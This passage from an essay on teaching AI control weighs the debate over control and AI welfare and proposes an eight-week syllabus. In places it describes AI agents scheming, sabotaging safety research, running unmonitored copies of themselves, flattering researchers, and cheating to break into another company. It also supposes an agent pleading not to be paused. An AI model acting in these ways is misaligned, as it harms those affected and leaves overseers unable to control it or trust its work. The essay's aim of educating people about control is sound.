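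| Access | Nothing stated | A list of everything the agent can do | The permissions that this harm requires |
| Safeguard | Nothing proposed | "Add a monitor" | How the monitor would catch this harm in time |
| Evidence | Nothing proposed | "Test it" | A specific test, and what a good result would leave uncertain |

The markers should first try the scale on a few old answers and report how often they agree. If one gives an answer 4 points and the other gives it 8, they need to revise the scale before using it.

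Students should take this part without AI help, because a chatbot could write a respectable threat model for them. Instructors who also want to know how well students work with AI should use a separate exercise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes research that found people's ability with AI to be a distinct trait from their ability alone.

For the comparison, the instructor assigns volunteers at random to the AI control class or to an equally long class on ordinary software security. Both groups take the test before and after their class. The test should have two versions, with half of each group starting on each version, so that an easier second test doesn't look like progress. The software security group can take the AI control class once the study is over.

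The main obstacle to measuring what students learn is that classes are small. A common rule of thumb is that a study comparing two groups needs about 16/d² people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, where d is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. For a moderate effect of 0.5, that is 64 people per group, or 128 in all. A study that split Tacoma's class of 22 into two equal groups could reliably detect only an effect of about 1.2, which would be very large for a short class. The same study with Harvard's 65 students could detect an effect of about 0.7.

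Several universities or student groups would therefore have to pool their students. However, students who share a teacher tend to do well or badly together. The formula used to calculate that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes also applies here. If the 64 people in a group attend eight sections of eight, and scores within a section have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 38 independent students. Randomly assigning individuals within each university helps, but they will still share teachers once the classes begin. Including pre-class scores in the analysis recovers some of the lost information.

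Four months later, both groups take a third version with new cases. If the students who took the AI control class are still ahead, they have retained something that a general security class doesn't teach. Many people won't come back, and if half of the 128 drop out, the study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 or larger. The organisers could pay people to take the retest or hold it in the first week of the next term. They should also report the earlier scores of those who dropped out, because if mostly weak students leave, the class will seem to have remembered more than it did.

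A student group with 15 members and no budget can't do all this, but it can do better than a survey. Its members could judge six new cases before the session, six others afterwards and six more at the start of the next term. The three rounds would take about an hour in total. Wen and colleagues have released their worksheet and examples for anyone to adapt. Without a comparison group, the students could find out if their judgments hadn't improved, but not whether the session had caused any improvement.

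Students look for trouble even in the full test because they know they are being tested. An instructor could also check what they do when they aren't expecting a test, as some companies do with simulated phishing emails. Students would agree at the start of the year to occasional unannounced checks. Then, during an unrelated project, their coding agent would request access to a folder it doesn't need, and the instructor would count how many students approved the request.

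## Is AI control worth teaching, and what should go with it?

Students who do well on a test of AI control may still have used their time poorly if another subject they could have studied matters more. Researchers disagree about how much AI control matters, and a few think it could make things worse. Most of the argument is in online essays and their comments, which are short enough to assign to a class.

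### What supporters claim

Nobody can yet verify a model's aims, and companies are using capable agents anyway. Supporters of control point out that a company can limit permissions, run monitors and review suspicious work before alignment research succeeds. Redwood Research wrote in 2024 that "no fundamental research breakthroughs are required" to do this well enough for the first very useful models. John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) quotes that passage at the start. A company can also test its safeguards now by having a red team attack them.

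Control also buys time, and supporters hope that researchers will use it to make progress on alignment. That time may be short. According to Transformer, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60% chance that AI research and development will run without any human involvement by the end of 2028. At the conference Transformer covered, people worried most that models doing this research might quietly sabotage it.

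The break-in at Hugging Face strengthened the supporters' case, because OpenAI could have run its existing monitors on the test, and put someone in charge of stopping it, without solving alignment.

### Systems far more capable than people

Control should eventually fail, because a monitor becomes less useful as the agent becomes more capable relative to it. Supporters of control agree. In a 2024 report quoted in the discussion of Wentworth's essay, Redwood expected it to be impossible to keep "wildly superintelligent" systems safe without alignment or some other method that doesn't treat the model as a black box.

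It is less clear how soon control would fail. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks it would probably still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, a term he concedes is vague. Another participant expected control to still work on systems as smart as the smartest humans, but thought people might have to accept less work from those systems.

Supporters next plan to use controlled models to help develop AI systems that people have good reason to trust. These systems would be capable enough to take over safety research from humans without being superintelligent. One participant replied that the most convincing ways to establish that trust also depend on the most unsolved research.

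This is a good reason to tell students when control stops working, but it doesn't count much against teaching control, because the university has to protect its records from the agent it has now.

### Slop instead of scheming

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has a more serious objection: he thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere than in scheming by early, roughly human-level AI, though he finds it sensible to put the chance of such scheming succeeding between 2% and 20%. In his simplified model, AI development has two stages. The first produces systems that can speed up research, and the second produces superintelligence, which will probably kill or permanently disempower everyone unless somebody has solved some hard alignment problems by then. Advocates of control hope the earlier systems will help solve those problems.

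He expects this to fail because of slop, which is work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. Suppose a company asks its models how to align a superintelligence and gets a plausible answer. The alignment team can't safely test the answer, because that would mean building the superintelligence, so the company goes ahead. This can happen without any scheming. In the same way, the university's agent could sincerely propose a new system for protecting student records that has a flaw no one on the staff can find, and even a perfect monitor for sabotage wouldn't flag it.

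Wentworth lists seven variations on this story. In one, the model flatters the researchers by finding clever arguments for ideas they already like. In another, someone correctly establishes that the model isn't scheming, but this doesn't show that its answer is right. He also argues that alignment research would suffer more than other fields because training rewards whatever appeals to the evaluators' biases when answers are hard to check. A model could therefore make real breakthroughs in mathematics while producing slop about alignment.

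Shlegeris called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations. He did not think it justified giving control less than about 20% of all safety research effort, because preventing a scheming model from escaping or sabotaging research seemed clearly worthwhile to him. He also counts getting useful research out of scheming models as part of control, though he acknowledged that researchers had mostly studied the simpler problem of preventing sudden catastrophes. He considers getting good research out of models that aren't scheming a separate problem, which he would like people to work on. Under his definition, control therefore does not address most slop.

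About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found where they disagree but had never debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

One reader of the essay tried to settle the question with invented numbers. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% in the first stage and 99% in the second. A billion dollars spent on control halves the first risk, and a billion spent on alignment reduces the second to 98%:

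| Extra spending | Chance of surviving the first stage | Chance of surviving the second stage | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |

The reader concluded that both are good value and that the model is therefore not a case against control. But by these figures, alignment adds 18 times as much, which is close to Wentworth's argument. The result depends on which stage is riskier. If the risk were 10% in both stages and the same money halved either risk, control and alignment would be equally valuable.

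The table also leaves out the main reason for wanting control, which is that controlled models could do alignment research. If they did enough sound research to reduce the second risk to 98%, spending on control would raise the overall chance to 1.9%, slightly more than spending on alignment would. So the disagreement is partly about whether that research would be sound, which students can see by changing the numbers.

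Evidence about scheming is still limited. *Transformer* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested in a simulation whether leading models would undermine safety research and found nothing concerning, though a model that would do so elsewhere might hold back during a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were cheating to get a better score, which is neither slop nor scheming against humanity, but monitoring would still have helped. This supports a smaller point in Shlegeris's reply, that control also addresses some dangers other than scheming.

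### Does control make deployment too easy?

Having a monitor might persuade a university to give an untrusted agent access to student records, which it would otherwise never do. Companies face the same temptation with more money at stake. One commenter noticed that OpenAI's published safety principles allow it to respond to risk by deploying a model in constrained environments or limiting it to trusted users. Most people would read this as a precaution against misuse, but the commenter thought the wording would also let the company keep using a model it knew to be misaligned.

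Shlegeris replied to a similar worry by saying that it applies to anything that gives AI developers more options, but that this doesn't make the worry wrong. Supporters generally assume that companies will deploy such models anyway, so the realistic alternative is deployment with worse safeguards. If so, control is an improvement at companies whose managers had already decided to deploy, but it may be a step backwards at companies where it persuaded them to.

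Kulveit (2025), in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, worries that successful control could prevent the public failures that lead governments to act. Kulveit argues that society has many ways of resisting a takeover, so most of the misaligned systems that control would stop would fail anyway, but only after doing some damage in public. That damage might persuade governments to regulate AI, as fatal accidents led them to regulate aviation. If a company catches the model privately, it has a strong incentive to announce only that its safety systems worked as designed. Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back ten-year floods. People feel safe and build houses next to the river, so a fifty-year flood does more harm than it would have without the dam.

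A defender of control answered that the most dangerous strategies wouldn't cause a visible accident. A model might run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company or plant flaws in safety research, and without monitoring, nobody would find out. The defender also expected public accidents to come only when it was too late for them to help. Another commenter thought it seemed "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit denied wanting anyone to create warning signs on purpose.

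The events of 2026 fit Kulveit's prediction fairly well. Warnings inside OpenAI in May and June changed little, but after its agents broke into another company, OpenAI paused some of its training and wrote new rules. The incident also counts against the defender's expectation about public accidents. But the new rules mostly require more monitoring, so OpenAI concluded that it had too little control. Some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say.

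Leaving AI agents uncontrolled is a harmful way to get warnings. Kulveit's main objection is that companies would keep quiet about what they catch agents attempting, and a legal duty to report serious attempts would address this directly. A class that teaches monitoring should therefore also discuss who outside the company is told when a monitor raises an alarm.

### Will it draw students away from alignment?

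Kulveit thinks control probably takes some resources from alignment but does not consider this its main drawback. In teaching, the effect must be small, because most courses spend so little time on control that doubling it would take little from alignment.

The worry makes more sense for careers, because a first course can influence what students go on to work on. Many students at Harvard said theirs had. A student who has built a monitor and watched it catch something may find control more attractive than a problem on which nobody can measure progress. That would be a poor reason to choose control, because how easily progress can be measured has little to do with how much a problem matters.

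Reading the dispute itself is a reasonable precaution. One commenter on Wentworth's essay guessed that such debates are valuable largely because they influence observers who are deciding what to work on, and another said this one had helped them decide. Wentworth, however, wrote that arguing about other people's research gives him headaches and never seems to teach him anything useful.

### If AI systems have interests

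Some philosophers think AI systems might have interests that matter morally, and AI welfare is the study of how to treat them if they do. In that case, we would judge a control scheme differently. The university reads its agent's reasoning, resets its memory, and deceives it in staged tests. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Long, Sebo and Sims that safety and welfare may be in tension because of practices like these.

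A critic in the discussion of Wentworth's essay put it more strongly, calling control on a large scale "a vast surveillance and enslavement apparatus". The critic would accept some moral horror to save the world, but not if control wouldn't save it. A supporter sympathised but replied that the actual techniques seem wrong only if it is bad to frustrate an AI system's desire to take over. The supporter also wanted people to find out what AI systems' preferences are and satisfy them where possible, for example by preserving a model to compensate it later. This reply doesn't adequately address deception, which can wrong someone who has no wish to take over. The offer of compensation is more persuasive, though people would have to keep their word.

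Alignment raises the same problem. In *AI alignment vs AI ethical treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. Bradley and Saad doubt that the most obvious solution, not creating such systems, is realistic. In his summary of a paper on AI welfare risks, Moret argues that reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour could each harm near-future AI systems. If so, the company that trained the maintenance agent may have wronged it before the university installed any safeguards.

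Nobody knows whether today's AI systems have interests. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think it is reasonable to take the possibility seriously for some current systems, and they warn that the uncertainty may be permanent. A model's reports about itself don't settle the question. According to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with the researcher Robert Long, Anthropic's Claude sometimes reports loneliness between conversations. Long doesn't dismiss such claims, but he isn't sure whether to believe them.

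Control may not be bad for AI systems on balance, because an AI takeover could be worse for their welfare, as Carl Shulman argues in an interview excerpted in *how do ai welfare and ai safety interact*. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, reports the view that safety and welfare are likely to conflict, but also a proposal that might serve both, which is to give AI systems rights to hold property and make contracts. Eleos AI's *Research priorities for AI welfare* also looks for measures that benefit both, such as ways of communicating and cooperating with AI systems. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that states resembling welfare would affect how a model behaves whether or not they matter morally, so safety researchers have their own reason to study them.

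The practical consequences for a class are modest. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) holds that moral consideration is compatible with oversight, interruption and correction, and recommends that researchers prefer reversible changes and avoid rewarding systems for displays of distress. Suppose the maintenance agent asks the administrator not to pause it because it would suffer. She can pause it anyway, save its memory, and record the request. She shouldn't treat the plea as proof, especially since a scheming agent would have reason to make it. Pausing the agent with its memory saved does it very little harm if it has interests, and preserves evidence an investigator would want.

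### Companies in the classroom

One student took the Harvard course partly because Barak is an industry expert, according to the class's first blog post. Barak also works at OpenAI, which raises the question of whether a teacher in that position can present the case against the industry fairly.

*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg, drew a short argument about courses with ties to OpenAI. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI's alignment team openly aims at AI capable of recursive self-improvement, compared the danger to that of building mirror-life bacteria, and feared that courses close to the company would dismiss such concerns. Another replied that the connection is acceptable as long as the instructor makes clear that many reasonable people find the AI companies' conduct highly irresponsible. The second commenter worried more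 that people who are deeply concerned about AI risk rarely get to teach, because of who becomes an academic in computer science.

The published syllabus partly addresses the first complaint. Harvard's course spent a whole session on recursive self-improvement, and the optional readings included *The Case Against the Singularity*. Judging by their titles, though, the readings were mostly about whether self-improvement will happen and how fast, and none was obviously about whether a company should attempt it.

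Four of the ten guest lecturers on the Harvard syllabus worked for OpenAI, and they were the only guests listed for the sessions on content policy and on economics. Barak wrote that OpenAI speakers were easier for him to get and that he knew which of them would suit the class. One reader was surprised, because other programmes have had success with unsolicited emails. Oxford also drew many of its guests from one company. Two of its four guest lecturers came from Google DeepMind, although the others were the academic Yoshua Bengio and a specialist in AI governance.

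Rinberg found "a reasonably strong desire" among students for more time to question the speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims. A few students thought that recording nearly every session discouraged candid discussion. Outside speakers could ask not to be recorded, and the staff could have given students a similar option by turning the camera off for the last half-hour. The student who accused the course of accepting industry work uncritically also blamed the room's group tables, which made it hard to see the rest of the class.

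The course does not seem to have led all students to the same opinion. In Harvard's evaluation, one student came away thinking AI safety was the world's most important problem, while another still expected AI to behave like a normal technology in the near future. This evidence comes from only a few written answers, and a slanted course could still leave students divided on that question while making all of them trust company safeguards too much.

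Money from outside the companies also has an influence. Below Rinberg's essay, a grantmaker offered possible help with administrative costs to universities that wanted to run a version of the course. Universities may need that help, but a commenter on Wentworth's essay described how funding from convinced donors can raise researchers' status, which makes their claims more convincing and attracts more funding. A student group whose core readings on control all come from Redwood Research should take that possibility as seriously as a university should take Barak's job at OpenAI.

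Rinberg thinks a similar course could work well without famous guests. He also thinks academia is well placed to check how robust published safety results are and when they fail to hold. An instructor without industry connections can teach students to do that, and may find it easier to be blunt about the results.

### What should go in the syllabus

A supporter of control would teach threat models, red-team exercises and the use of monitors, and would probably also cover how to get useful research out of a model that may be sabotaging it. Someone persuaded by Wentworth would spend more time on theory, on how to judge work that nobody can easily check, and on why methods that succeed with one model fail with the next. The Fields Academy's course, for example, has a week on mathematical models of agency, including why an agent might seek power or resist correction. Someone persuaded by Kulveit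 would teach accident reporting and regulation, and perhaps containment methods based on formal proof, which Kulveit expects to carry over better to stronger systems.

These lists are compatible. Shlegeris says control isn't a complete plan, Redwood says in its own report that superintelligence will need alignment, and Wentworth doesn't deny that early models might scheme. They disagree about how much weight each item deserves, which a survey course doesn't have to settle. MAIA's current outline already puts control in the same course as threat models, interpretability and governance, including liability law. Its control session includes scalable oversight, which is the closest most syllabuses come to addressing slop.

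An eight-week course could combine them as follows. The plan is a suggestion, and nobody has tested it:

| Week | Topic | A question for discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threat models | Which harms need a misaligned agent, and which need only a careless one? |
| 2 | Alignment | What would show that training had given a model the intended aims? |
| 3 | Work that people can't judge | How would the staff notice a sincere but flawed repair? |
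| 4 | Security practice | Which permissions would a careful employer refuse a new employee? |
| 5 | Control: monitors and red teams | What did the red team not try? |
| 6 | Control: alarms and organisations | Who could have stopped OpenAI's test in June? |
| 7 | Governance | Which caught attempts should a company have to report? |
| 8 | The case against control, and AI welfare | What evidence would change your mind? |

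Control gets two weeks here, far more than in most current courses, and security practice gets its own week because so much of control depends on it. The last week needs a speaker who disagrees with the instructor. If none is available, two students can argue Wentworth's and Shlegeris's sides from the original texts, then swap.

The instructor should state control's assumptions in week 5, before students build anything. Control assumes that the agent may be trying to get past the safeguards but is not so capable that the overseers have no chance. It also assumes that someone will act on an alarm, and that the time gained will go towards something useful, such as alignment research or better rules. Any of these assumptions can be false in a particular case, and students could mark each one true, false or unknown for the university's agent before deciding how much to rely on its monitor.
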